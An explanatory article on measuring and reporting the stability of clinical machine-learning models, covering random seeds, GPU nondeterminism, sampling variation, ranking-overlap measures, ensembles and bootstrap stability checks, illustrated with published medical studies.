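# Reporting the stability and variance of clinical machine-learning models before deployment

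## How a clinical model is trained and why retraining changes its predictions

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that turns a patient's data into an estimated risk, or a class, for a health outcome. Some are regression formulas with a handful of inputs, and others are neural networks with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each: a logistic regression that estimates the risk of a permanent stoma after surgery for an obstructing colon cancer, and a deep-learning model that uses a normal-looking heart tracing to estimate whether the patient has atrial fibrillation.

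Developers fit clinical models to the records of past patients, in a process that usually involves chance. If a developer fits the same model twice to the same records, the two versions can have almost the same overall accuracy and still give the same patient different risk estimates. Reporting a model's stability means measuring how much these estimates vary when the model is refitted and telling the people who will rely on them, preferably before the model goes into use.

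### What the model produces and how people judge it

Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, pays for care management teams who phone, text or visit patients to sort out medicines, appointments and transport. No team can reach everybody, so the teams have to choose whom to contact. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) describe one such service in Washington State in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, and several of them work for the company that runs it. In the first months of their study, a model estimated each patient's probability of an emergency visit or hospital stay within 120 days. The teams received a ranked list every month and were told to concentrate on the top 30%.

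The model gives each patient a probability, called a risk estimate. Developers can't check a single risk estimate directly, because a patient with an estimate of 20% either ends up in hospital or doesn't. They instead check the estimates for all test patients, and the averaged results are called the model's aggregate performance.

Two of these figures, the AUC and calibration, come up constantly. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. As they point out, dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would not change the AUC, which depends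 only on the ranking, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against the more extensive operation. The AUC can't detect this kind of error, so calibration is needed too. Calibration is the agreement between estimated risks and the observed frequency of the outcome. For example, about one in five patients with an estimate near 20% should have the outcome.

A decision threshold is the estimated risk at or above which a clinician recommends an action, and it should be based on medical reasoning about harms. For ADNEX the usual threshold is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a cancer justifies. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. With a 10% threshold, a woman at 9% and a woman at 11% may get different surgery. The care manager's list also has a cut-off, but it is a rank, so whether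 a patient gets a call also depends on everyone else's estimates.

### A training run, step by step

A training run is one complete fitting of a model, from its random starting point to its final weights. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts until the model's estimates fit the recorded outcomes. For a neural network, a training run goes roughly as follows.

The developer first divides the patients at random into three parts, one for fitting the model, one for choosing its settings, and one for the final test. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) used 80%, 10% and 10% of patients for these parts when predicting hospital admissions at Stanford. A different random split puts different patients into the fitting part, so chance plays a role before fitting starts.

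Next, the software sets the network's initial weights, typically to small random numbers centred on zero. The weights must differ from one another because if all the units in a layer started identical, every correction would change them in the same way and the layer would behave like a single unit.

Then the fitting begins. The software shuffles the training patients and takes a small batch of them (512 at a time in the Stanford work). It computes a risk estimate $p$ for each and compares it with the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The usual penalty, or loss, is

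$$-[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$$

For a patient who had the event, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The software calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the batch's average loss, moves it a small step in that direction, and takes the next batch. After one pass through all the patients, called an epoch, it typically reshuffles them and starts again. Each step depends on which patients are in the batch and on the weights left by the previous steps, so a different shuffle takes the weights through a different sequence of values.

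Developers deliberately add randomness when training many networks. Dropout sets a random selection of the network's internal outputs to zero at each training step, which makes the network less likely to fit quirks of individual patients. Developers of image models often flip or crop the training images at random for a similar reason.

All of this comes from the computer's random number generator. The developer sets a single number at the start, called a random seed, which fixes the generator's whole sequence. Some models other than neural networks also use a seed. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) lists random forests and gradient boosting, two methods that combine many decision trees, among the common algorithms for tabular data with randomness in their training. The care managers' risk model in Washington State used gradient boosting.

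The last source of chance, which the seed does not control, is the order in which a computer adds numbers. Computers round numbers, so this order can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most neural-network training, split a sum among thousands of parallel threads and may add the pieces in whatever order they arrive. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) trained a small network 1,000 times on identical inputs, with one order-dependent operation as the only source of variation. They got 1,000 different sets of weights, all with similar loss. People accept this variation because the order-dependent operation is faster. Training took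 0.18 seconds with it and 0.48 seconds with a deterministic one.

How avoidable this is depends on the hardware. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that, with other sources of randomness removed, training repeated exactly on CPUs, but on GPUs the weights diverged within 100 steps. It calls this noise unavoidable, which now looks too strong. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, Shkolnikov (2026) trained an ECG classifier that reached identical final weights on repeated runs, partly by using only operations with a fixed order. That guarantee holds only for runs on the same hardware. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that the settings that force determinism on one type of GPU do not carry over to another, and that models trained on two types can match in accuracy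 while their predictions differ considerably.

### One answer or many

It may seem odd that a rounding error in the sixteenth digit could matter to a patient. For some models it can't. Logistic regression computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

where the $x$ values are the patient's data and the $b$ values are the weights. If one plots the loss against the weights, the surface is a bowl, and with a mild penalty on large weights the bowl has exactly one lowest point. A deterministic solver uses all the patients at every step, with no shuffling, and walks down to that point. Run it again on the same data and it arrives at the same place.

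A neural network has layers of units between input and output, and its loss surface has many local minima. It also tends to have far more weights than the data can determine. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) trained a network with 33,841 weights on 500 patients in one condition. Very many settings of those weights fit the 500 patients about equally well but can give different predictions for a new patient. The path of the training run determines which setting the developer gets.

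In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained an image classifier deterministically, then trained it again after changing one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, a change in about the tenth decimal place. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch and by more than 10 after three, but by the end of training they were 90.0% and 90.12%. Yet over 100 runs with such one-bit changes, pairs of networks gave different answers on 10.6% of the test images, nearly the same as the 10.7% for networks that started from entirely new random weights. When they repeated the experiment with a linear model, no test predictions changed.

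The images showed everyday objects, so the 10% figure can't be applied to patients. But the mechanism is general enough to apply to clinical models. Removing the sources of chance one by one may barely reduce the variation, because any source that remains can produce nearly all of it.

Miller and Blume simulated patients whose true risks they knew, trained each model 100 times on the same 500 patients, and measured the width of the band that held the middle 95% of each patient's risk estimates. For patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the band was 13.7 percentage points wide with the two-layer network and zero with logistic regression fitted by a deterministic solver. It was 8.3 points wide when logistic regression was fitted in random batches, because that kind of solver stops near the minimum of the loss but not always at the same point. The logistic regressions of Lopez-Martinez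 and colleagues also varied between runs, even though every run started with all weights at zero. Readers therefore need to know which solver was used to tell whether retraining a logistic regression could change its predictions.

### Four sources of variation

Seed sensitivity is how much results change when only the random seed changes and the data and settings stay fixed. The 13.7 points above are a measure of it. (Hardware noise strictly falls outside the definition, but in practice it is often mixed in, since few developers switch it off.)

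Sampling variation is how much results change when the model is built on a different sample of patients from the same population. A developer with only one dataset can imitate this with the bootstrap, which rebuilds the model on samples drawn with replacement from the original patients. No solver removes sampling variation. When Miller and Blume drew 500 new patients for each run, the band for the deterministic logistic regression widened from zero to 26 points, and the band for the two-layer network widened from 13.7 to 49.1. For the network, the effect of the seed was less than a third of the effect of resampling the patients, so a developer who varied only the seed would miss most of the variation. Miller and Blume describe the two effects as comparable in size, which is generous for this case.

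The developer, rather than a random number generator, chooses the model type. Two equally competent teams with the same data might choose differently, one using a neural network and the other a regression. Earlier work that Miller and Blume cite found that models with similar discrimination could give the same person markedly different risk estimates, enough to alter clinical decisions.

A generative model's answers can also vary without retraining. A large language model builds its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece from a set of probabilities, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, repeatedly asked two language models whether each of 2,258 students would screen positive for depression. One model gave inconsistent answers for 23.6%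 of the students and the other for 1.5%.

The standard remedy is to set the "temperature", which controls the randomness of the drawing, to zero, but answers can still vary. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave four models the cases of 100 invented kidney patients three times each at temperature zero and asked which protective drugs were missing. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average overlap between a model's repeated answers ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the models. The researchers attribute the remaining variability to rounding and to the way providers process many users' requests together. An experiment on image generators supports this explanation. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that an image made with a fixed prompt and seed usually changed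 when the GPU processed it alongside other requests, while repeating the same batch reproduced it bit for bit.

### Reproducible is not the same as stable

A developer who fixes the seed, on hardware that behaves, can repeat a training run and get the same model back. That is reproducibility, and it is worth having. An auditor can rebuild the model and confirm that it is the one in the published paper. Stability is about what happens when the seed changes. Couckuyt, Seurinck and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in translational machine learning*, recommend both: a fixed seed so that others can repeat the work, and a systematic test of several seeds to see whether the models perform alike. (They keep the word "stability" itself for the effect of small changes in the training set. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues use it for changes of seed, and the idea is the same.)

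Fixing the seed makes a training run reproducible, which is easy to confuse with making its predictions independent of the seed. Suppose seed 1 always gives a patient a risk of 8%, seed 2 always gives the same patient 13%, and the decision threshold is 10%. Both runs are reproducible, but the patient's treatment depends on which seed the developer chose. Shkolnikov raises this objection to seed-fixing and replaces the random initial weights with fixed mathematical patterns. This removes the initialization seed, but the developer still has to choose a pattern. Shkolnikov tried four families of patterns, and average performance gave no reason to prefer one over another.

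### The released model

Hospitals don't normally see this variation. A developer may train the model many times, but then picks one version and freezes its weights. The version that the developer publishes, sells or puts into use is the released model. If a clinician enters the same patient's data twice, the model gives the same estimate both times, apart from tiny differences that the GPU can introduce. When Shanmugavelu and colleagues froze a network and let only the order of additions vary, its outputs changed by a few parts in a million, which would matter only for a patient whose estimate was almost exactly at the threshold.

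A released model's consistency at the bedside is no evidence that its estimates would stay similar after retraining. *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision* (2026) reports results from models trained with one seed each, and acknowledges that such a result is one sample from the distribution of outcomes the training procedure can produce. A hospital using a released model also has only one sample. Only the developer can repeat the training to find out what other runs would have predicted for a given patient.

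When the developer updates the model, the hospital receives the result of a second training run. A patient whose record hasn't changed may then cross a decision threshold or drop off the care manager's list. Some of these changes may be real improvements from newer records or a better method, while others may come from a different seed. An update often changes the seed, the training patients and the settings at once, so comparing the old version with the new one cannot separate their effects.

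When a provider runs a language model on its own computers, the hospital may not know that the version has changed. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* warns that updates are not always visible to users and can change the answers to identical prompts. Requesting a fixed version helps only while the provider keeps it running. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, the researchers later tried to check whether a small change of temperature had affected their results, but they couldn't do so for two of their ten model configurations because the provider had already retired the fixed versions.

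## Differences between training runs on the same data

To isolate the effect of the random seed, a developer retrains the model with a different seed and keeps the patients, settings and test data the same. Any difference between the two models then comes from randomness in training.

To put this exactly, let $f_s$ be the model that a training procedure produces from data $D$, settings $h$ and seed $s$:

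$$f_s = \mathrm{Train}(D, h, s)$$

The seed sensitivity of a result is the spread of that result as $s$ changes while $D$ and $h$ stay the same. The result can be the AUC of $f_s$, the list of the 30 patients with the highest estimates, or the estimate $f_s(x)$ for a single patient with data $x$, and seed sensitivity can differ greatly among them. When a developer calls a model stable across seeds, the reader needs to know which of these results the developer compared.

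*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) lists "predictive multiplicity" and "the Rashomon effect" as names for this kind of disagreement, and adds that industry calls it "churn". People also use these names for disagreement between models trained on different data, so a paper about multiplicity isn't necessarily about seeds.

### Ten runs on 1.58 million patients

Lopez-Martinez and colleagues at Google and Stanford ran the experiment with the care manager's problem in mind. They used the records of 1,576,215 Stanford patients and trained models to estimate the risk of an unplanned hospital admission in the next 30 days. One task covered emergency admissions for any cause, and the others covered potentially preventable admissions for diabetes, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition.

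To imitate real use, the models produced a new estimate on the first day of every month from January 2009 to December 2021 for each adult with some hospital contact in the previous year. The emergency task alone involved about 67 million estimates. In the development data, an emergency admission followed only 0.17% of the monthly estimates, and a diabetes admission followed only 701 out of about five million.

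For each task, the researchers trained a logistic regression ten times and a neural network ten times, changing only the seed within each set of ten runs. The neural network had three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units, with dropout after each. They chose ten runs because the stability measures had stopped changing by then.

The AUC barely varied between runs. The researchers also calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare events better because it depends on how many of the patients with high estimates go into hospital. Its standard deviation across runs was below 0.01 for every model, but the diabetes network's area was only 0.0057, so a standard deviation just under 0.01 would be larger than the area itself. The researchers called these standard deviations hard to interpret and proposed two other measures.

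### Who is on the list, and in what order

A care manager with time for 30 patients needs to know whether another training run would have picked the same 30. Let $L_s$ be the list of the $K$ patients with the highest estimates in the run with seed $s$, and $L_t$ the same list for seed $t$. The Jaccard index of two runs is the number of patients on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

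$$\mathrm{Jaccard}(s, t) = \frac{|L_s \cap L_t|}{|L_s \cup L_t|}$$

Two lists of ten that share seven names contain 13 different names between them, so their index is 7/13, or 0.54. The index is lower than most people would guess, since 70% of each list is the same. An index of 0.5 means that two thirds of each list is the same. With $N$ runs, the top-$K$ overlap is the average index over all pairs of runs (45 pairs for ten runs):

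$$J(K) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{s<t} \mathrm{Jaccard}(s, t)$$

Agreement was higher among the logistic regressions than among the networks on all four tasks and at every list length. It was also lower for shorter lists, so the seed matters most for the services with the fewest staff. The test patients were a tenth of the total, so a list of 100 in the test data corresponds to about 1,000 patients a month across the whole health system.

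The second measure, Kendall's rank correlation, compares the order of all the patients. Take every possible pair of patients and check whether two runs put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs are in the same order, $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, and there are $n$ patients, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

Suppose one run ranks four patients A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D. Both runs order five of the six pairs the same way, so Kendall's $\tau$ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

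The team also used a weighted version in which patients near the top count for more. They reasoned that nobody acts on the order of the patients at the bottom. A patient at rank $r$ has weight $1/(r+1)$, and swapping two patients counts for the sum of their weights.

| Task | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, network | $\tau$, logistic regression | $\tau$, network | Weighted $\tau$, logistic regression | Weighted $\tau$, network |
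|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any emergency | 0.905 | 0.912 | 0.965 | 0.931 | 0.991 | 0.982 |
| COPD | 0.889 | 0.923 | 0.927 | 0.954 | 0.986 | 0.983 |
| Diabetes | 0.827 | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.588 | 0.980 | 0.831 |
| Heart failure | 0.872 | 0.879 | 0.987 | 0.885 | 0.995 | 0.970 |

Diabetes stands out, with a $\tau$ of 0.59 for the network and 0.91 for logistic regression. If no patients have tied estimates, the share of pairs in opposite orders is $(1-\tau)/2$. There were some ties, so this gives only approximate shares: about one pair of patients in five for two diabetes networks, and one in twenty for two logistic regressions. A developer who chose by AUC would have taken the network, at 0.89 against 0.83, and got a ranking that depended far more on the seed. The precision-recall area was higher for logistic regression, at 0.0177 against 0.0057.

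The small number of diabetes admissions can't be the whole explanation, because the COPD network gave a steadier ranking than the heart failure network even though COPD had fewer admissions in the development data (1,228 versus 2,369).

COPD is also the exception to the general pattern, because there the network had a higher unweighted $\tau$ than the logistic regression. This wouldn't be a reason to prefer the network for a care manager's list, because the logistic regression was very slightly ahead on the weighted measure and its top-$K$ lists overlapped more at every length. The network's advantage must therefore be mostly in the order of low-risk patients, whom the care manager wouldn't phone.

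The weighted figures are mostly above 0.97, which Lopez-Martinez and colleagues take as a sign that the order is more stable among the highest-ranked patients. This is compatible with their finding that short lists overlap least, because most comparisons involving a top patient are with the many thousands of patients at low risk, and those pairs are easy to order. If the top 200 patients change places among themselves, the weighted $\tau$ hardly moves, while a list of 30 could change a great deal. For a service that works from a short list, the overlap is more useful.

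Neither measure shows how widely one patient's estimates range or how often a recommendation changes. Miller and Blume propose separate measures for these. The Stanford experiment also compared risk estimates from pairs of networks, which could differ considerably for the same patient. The largest differences were among the highest-ranked patients on the emergency task, but more often among patients in the middle of the ranking for COPD and diabetes.

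### Chest X-rays, scans and heart tracings

Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) found much the same with images in *Individual predictions matter*. They retrained CheXNet, a network trained to detect 14 findings on chest X-rays, 50 times on the same data. Every run started from the same weights, pretrained on everyday photographs, and only the order of the training images changed.

On 22,433 test X-rays, the AUC for pneumonia averaged 0.760 across training runs, and 95% of the runs fell within a band 0.023 wide. Estimates for individual X-rays, however, varied widely between runs. For one X-ray, the pneumonia estimate ranged from the 48th to the 95th percentile of all test X-rays. Across all X-rays and findings, the gap between the highest and lowest percentile averaged 43 points, and the highest estimate was typically more than ten times the lowest.

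These ratios compare the highest and lowest estimates from 50 runs, and many of the estimates were very small. The average pneumonia estimate was 1.2%, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.4 percentage points, so a large ratio could reflect a small absolute difference. The percentile figures are harder to dismiss, since they would determine which X-rays a radiologist reads first.

Zech and colleagues also explain how the AUC can stay nearly the same when individual estimates change between training runs. The AUC averages over a huge number of pairs of X-rays, so when some estimates rise and others fall, newly correct rankings roughly cancel out newly incorrect ones.

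In the largest recent replication, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 1,500 networks on a wider range of images: blood cell images, abdominal CT scans, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They trained 50 copies of each type of network on each dataset, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. They called a case unstable if the 50 copies did not all give the same answer. The share of unstable cases ranged from 1.2% for the most stable combination of network and dataset, on blood cells, to 50% for the least stable, on breast ultrasound.

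A case counted as unstable if even one of the 50 copies of the model gave a different prediction from the rest, so the predictions for the 50% of cases that were unstable were not necessarily close to evenly split. The breast ultrasound dataset was also very small, with 546 training images and 156 test images, but many clinical datasets are small too.

The paper's title calls the models "equally valid", but whether they are depends on the statistical test. When the team compared overall accuracies, only two of the 1,000 networks in the main experiment were distinguishably worse than the best of their group. A stricter test, which checks whether two networks make mistakes on the same images, separated many more. For one network on abdominal CT, only 12% of the other copies were indistinguishable from the best copy on the test set. Still, a developer could not have picked the best copy in advance,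 because accuracy on the validation images poorly predicted accuracy on the test images.

Lockfisch and colleagues also found that seed sensitivity tends to fall as accuracy rises, since two runs that are both nearly always right can seldom disagree. On the retinal scans, replacing a network of 5.3 million parameters with one of 19.5 million raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1% and the share of stable cases by 9.9 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and barely more stable. A larger network is therefore not necessarily less stable, although some individual cases that were stable with the small network became unstable with the large one.

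Performance on rare conditions can be unstable even when the overall figure looks fine. Shkolnikov also trained the ECG classifier from ordinary random weights with 20 seeds, and its average AUC across all heart rhythms varied by 4.1 percentage points. For supraventricular arrhythmia, the AUC ranged from 0.766 to 0.969. Only 14 test patients had this rhythm, so changes in the estimates for a few of them could account for much of the variation. For paced rhythm, which 28 patients had, the AUC ranged from 0.861 to 0.979.

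### Large pretrained medical models

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a very large collection of images or text, and adapt it to a clinical task. A shared starting point may not make the runs more similar, since all 50 runs in the CheXNet experiment started from the same weights and still differed. Results from 2026 are mixed.

*Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) reports on four pretrained models that its authors adapted to chest X-rays, first with one seed and then with three more. For two of them the standard deviation of the AUC over the repeat seeds was 0.001 or less. For another, CheXWorld, it was 0.014. CheXWorld's AUC was 0.616 with the original seed and averaged 0.579 with the other three, so anyone who saw only the first result would have thought it nearly four points better. (None of the four was close to clinical use, with AUCs below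 0.7.)

Some models vary little between training runs. In *Nanopath* (2026), researchers trained pathology models from scratch with three seeds. Two training recipes gave overall scores of about 0.62 and 0.65, with standard deviations between seeds of 0.0023 and 0.0004. The researchers used such figures to set a rule that an improvement counted as real only if it exceeded 0.004. Few developers have a rule like this, though it requires only a handful of extra runs.

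Calibration can also depend on the seed. *MVC-Bench* (2026) tests medical models that handle images and text together, with three seeds each. Calibration was stable across seeds for some pretrained models but varied much more for others, especially variants of MedCLIP.

Models with similar overall scores can also make different kinds of mistakes. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) concerns software that finds pen marks, folds and blurred areas on microscope slides. Two training runs had similar F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with sensitivity (the share of faults the software finds). But one run had better precision and the other had better sensitivity. The paper concludes that the random seed changes the balance between precision and sensitivity rather than the overall quality of the model. Two runs are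 weak evidence for this, but a clinic would notice whether a tool raises too many false alarms or misses too many faults.

These figures are all for whole test sets. Given the CheXNet results, a small standard deviation in an overall score isn't evidence that individual patients' estimates are stable.

### Cameras and routines that were not in the training data

The experiments so far mostly used test data that resembled the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), mostly at Google, asked what happens when the two differ in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. They worried that these models might behave differently once in use, and that the developer couldn't detect this from the ordinary test.

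One of their medical examples was a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in their random starting weights for the final stage of training, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera not represented in the training data. The AUC varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new camera's test set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference in variation was larger than the sample sizes could easily explain (p = 0.007). Two versions with almost identical calibration on the four familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one.

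Their evidence from a skin-disease classifier is weaker. Accuracy varied more between versions of the model within some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could explain this for three of the four groups. For the fourth, the p-value was 0.03, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

The third example used hospital records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The researchers trained 15 networks, five seeds for each of three designs, and all 15 scored similarly on ordinary test data. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. These changes mostly affect traces of hospital routine, such as when staff order tests, and shouldn't much alter a good estimate of kidney risk. The scores fell and spread further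 apart. Of two networks that differed only in their seed, one was far more sensitive to the changes, and most of the decisions that flipped in one network were for different patients or times than those that flipped in the other.

So the seed had partly determined how much a network relied on the hospital's routine. A second hospital with different routines could get a robust model or a fragile one, and the original test would not distinguish them. A developer who measures seed sensitivity only on patients from the training hospital will probably underestimate it for patients at other hospitals. Removing the time stamps was a fairly simple repair in this case, and a network trained without them did just as well on the ordinary test.

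### Averaging several runs

The usual remedy for seed sensitivity is an ensemble, a model whose output is the average of several separately trained models. The arithmetic is simple. For a patient with data $x$, write the estimate from one run as

$$f_s(x) = m(x) + e_s(x)$$

where $m(x)$ is the average over all possible seeds and $e_s(x)$ is the part due to this particular seed, with variance $\sigma^2(x)$. If the developer picks $M$ seeds independently, the chance parts partly cancel, and the variance of the average is

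$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{M} f_s(x)\right) = \frac{\sigma^2(x)}{M}$$

Averaging $M$ runs divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{M}$, so averaging ten should cut it by 68%. When Zech and colleagues averaged their CheXNet runs in groups of ten, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell from 0.543 to 0.169, a drop of 69%.

Lopez-Martinez and colleagues tested ensembling as a remedy on their emergency task. They built ten ensembles of ten networks each to measure how much ensembles vary, but training 100 networks took too much computation to repeat for the other tasks. The mean AUC was 0.9111 for both single networks and ensembles. Kendall's $\tau$ rose from 0.931 for single networks to 0.980 for ensembles, above the logistic regression's 0.965, and the ensembles' top-$K$ lists overlapped more than the logistic regression's did.

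The make-up of the lists also varied less with ensembles. With single networks and a list of 30, the shares of men and women each varied by about 10 percentage points, or three patients, across the ten runs. With ensembles the range was 4.9 points. The range fell from 9.9 points to 4.9 for white patients, from 6.0 to 2.4 for Asian patients, and from 4.4 to 1.7 for Black patients. Black patients made up only 3.85% of the dataset, so even a small range is large relative to their share. An audit of a single run could therefore find a list more or less balanced than the one another run would produce, though these results don't show that the networks favoured one group.

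An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times the training, and whoever runs it has to store and run all ten. The extra computation is minor for a small network on tabular records, but for large image models it may be too slow or too expensive. *Reducing Variability of Multiple Instance Learning Methods for Digital Pathology* (2025) proposes a method that needs less computation for classifying whole microscope slides. It averages the weights of several models, rather than their outputs, to produce a single network.

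Averaging leaves $m(x)$ alone. If nearly every run underestimates a patient's risk, the ensemble will underestimate it too, and very consistently. Lockfisch and colleagues saw this on chest X-rays, where some cases were wrong in every copy. They used a different kind of ensemble, which gives an answer only when all its members agree and otherwise refers the case to a human expert. This increased agreement for most networks and datasets, but on breast ultrasound two of the four networks became less stable by the team's measure. (They regard the measure as conservative, because a case could not count as stable if the other ensemble in the comparison gave no answer.)

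D'Amour and colleagues also warn that if some runs have learned to rely on hospital routine and others haven't, an average of all the runs may do worse at a new hospital than a carefully chosen single run. An ensemble reduces noise well, but it does not replace testing under the conditions in which people will use the model.

### Published ensembles, trained again

Ensembles still vary from one training run to the next. In *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023) retrained leading published algorithms for finding prostate cancer on MRI, finding pancreatic cancer on CT, and estimating the risk that a lung nodule is malignant. They trained the prostate and pancreas algorithms, both ensembles of five networks, seven times each, and the lung algorithm, an ensemble of 20, ten times. Each algorithm's training data stayed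 the same across its runs, and GPU time was limited to about 4,000 hours.

The AUC differed between the best and worst training by 2.3 percentage points for prostate cancer, 3.8 for pancreatic cancer and 1.7 for lung nodules. Averaging had reduced the variation more for pancreatic cancer than for prostate cancer. The standard deviation of the AUC was 0.022 for single networks and 0.012 for ensembles in pancreatic cancer, compared with 0.010 and 0.008 in prostate cancer. These figures are rough because they come from only seven trainings.

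Differences of this size can mislead researchers who are comparing methods. The team used the paired bootstrap, a standard significance test, to compare pairs of ensembles from the same training procedure. About 5% of comparisons should have given a p-value below 0.05 by chance, but 26 of 174 (15%) did. The 174 comparisons count each pair in both directions, so they provide less independent evidence than 174 separate pairs would, but single networks gave a similar rate of 16%. The test accounts for chance in the choice of test patients but not in training. The researchers also estimated that if every team in a prostate cancer competition retrained its entry, the current winner would have only a 38% chance of winning again.

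The problem also affects segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or tumour. *Random effects during training* (2024) reports 50 runs of one popular method on scans of the brain, hippocampus and heart. On a single held-out test set, the best seed was "significantly" better than 0% to 76% of the other seeds, depending on the task.

Bosma and colleagues nevertheless argue that for clinical use "the performance of the trained algorithm matters, not the stability of the training method". This is fair for the AUC, because a hospital can measure the released model's AUC directly and doesn't need to know the AUCs of models from other training runs. But testing the released model can't reveal which patients would have had a different estimate from another run, whether the model is a single network or an ensemble.

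For an ensemble, though, the developer can estimate how far each test patient's estimate would move after a complete retraining without training a second ensemble. If the $M$ members differ only in their seeds, the standard deviation of their estimates for a patient, divided by $\sqrt{M}$, approximates the standard deviation of the ensemble's estimate across retrainings. For example, if ten networks' estimates for a patient have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the ensemble's estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. This calculation would not work unchanged for the algorithms that Bosma and colleagues retrained, because each member of those ensembles had learned from a different subset of the patients.

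## Differences due to the patients sampled and the type of model

Sampling variation is hard to measure because a developer usually has only one set of patients, although they can retrain the model with a new seed as often as the budget allows.

In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2022) proposed a way to measure stability that several later papers have adopted. They begin with a simulation, in which the researcher knows every person's true risk.

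### From the population average to one person

In the simulated population, half the people have the outcome. A single variable determines each person's risk, and ten other variables are noise. Riley and Collins drew a sample of people and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which shrinks the weights and sets some to zero. They did this 1,000 times with a new sample each time, and applied every model to the same 100,000 other people, so each of those people received 1,000 risk estimates.

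They looked at the stability of these estimates at four levels: the mean for the whole population, the distribution across the population, the mean for a subgroup, and the estimate for one person.

The mean estimate across the population is the first to stabilize as the sample size grows. Of the models trained on 100 people, 95% had a mean estimate between about 42% and 58%, and the true value was 50%. With 5,000 people, the range narrowed to 49% to 51%.

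Two models built on 100 people each could give low, middling and high risk estimates to quite different numbers of people in the same population. When the distribution of estimates is this unstable, any one model is likely to be miscalibrated. Calibration curves, which plot the observed frequency of the outcome against the estimated risk, varied widely between models at this sample size. They became more stable at 385 people, the minimum sample size that Riley and Collins calculate for this problem.

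The subgroup consisted of people with low values of the one variable that mattered. Most of the models built on data from 100 people estimated this group's mean risk at between 10% and 30%.

For one person with a true risk of about 50%, estimates from the same models ranged from 14% to 85%. Estimates for individuals still varied a great deal with 385 people in the sample. Even with 5,000, the estimates for a person with a true risk of 50% could be wrong by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

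A developer who meets the minimum sample size can therefore expect a sound average estimate and reasonable calibration, but individual patients' estimates may still depend heavily on which patients were sampled. Riley and Collins consider stability at the individual level typically the most important, because clinicians use these models to make decisions about individuals.

### The bootstrap, step by step

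Researchers cannot collect 1,000 new samples of real patients, so Riley and Collins use the bootstrap instead. Their procedure for a dataset of $n$ patients is as follows.

1. Build the model in the usual way and record its estimate $\hat p_i$ for each patient $i$.
2. Draw $n$ patients at random from the dataset, with replacement. Some patients will appear twice or more, and about 37% won't appear at all.
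3. Build a new model on this sample, repeating every step that led to the original model, such as selecting variables, tuning settings and fitting the weights.
4. Apply the new model to all the original patients and record its estimates $\hat p_{bi}$, where $b$ is the number of the bootstrap sample.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $B$ models. Riley and Collins recommend at least 200 and give 1,000 as an example.
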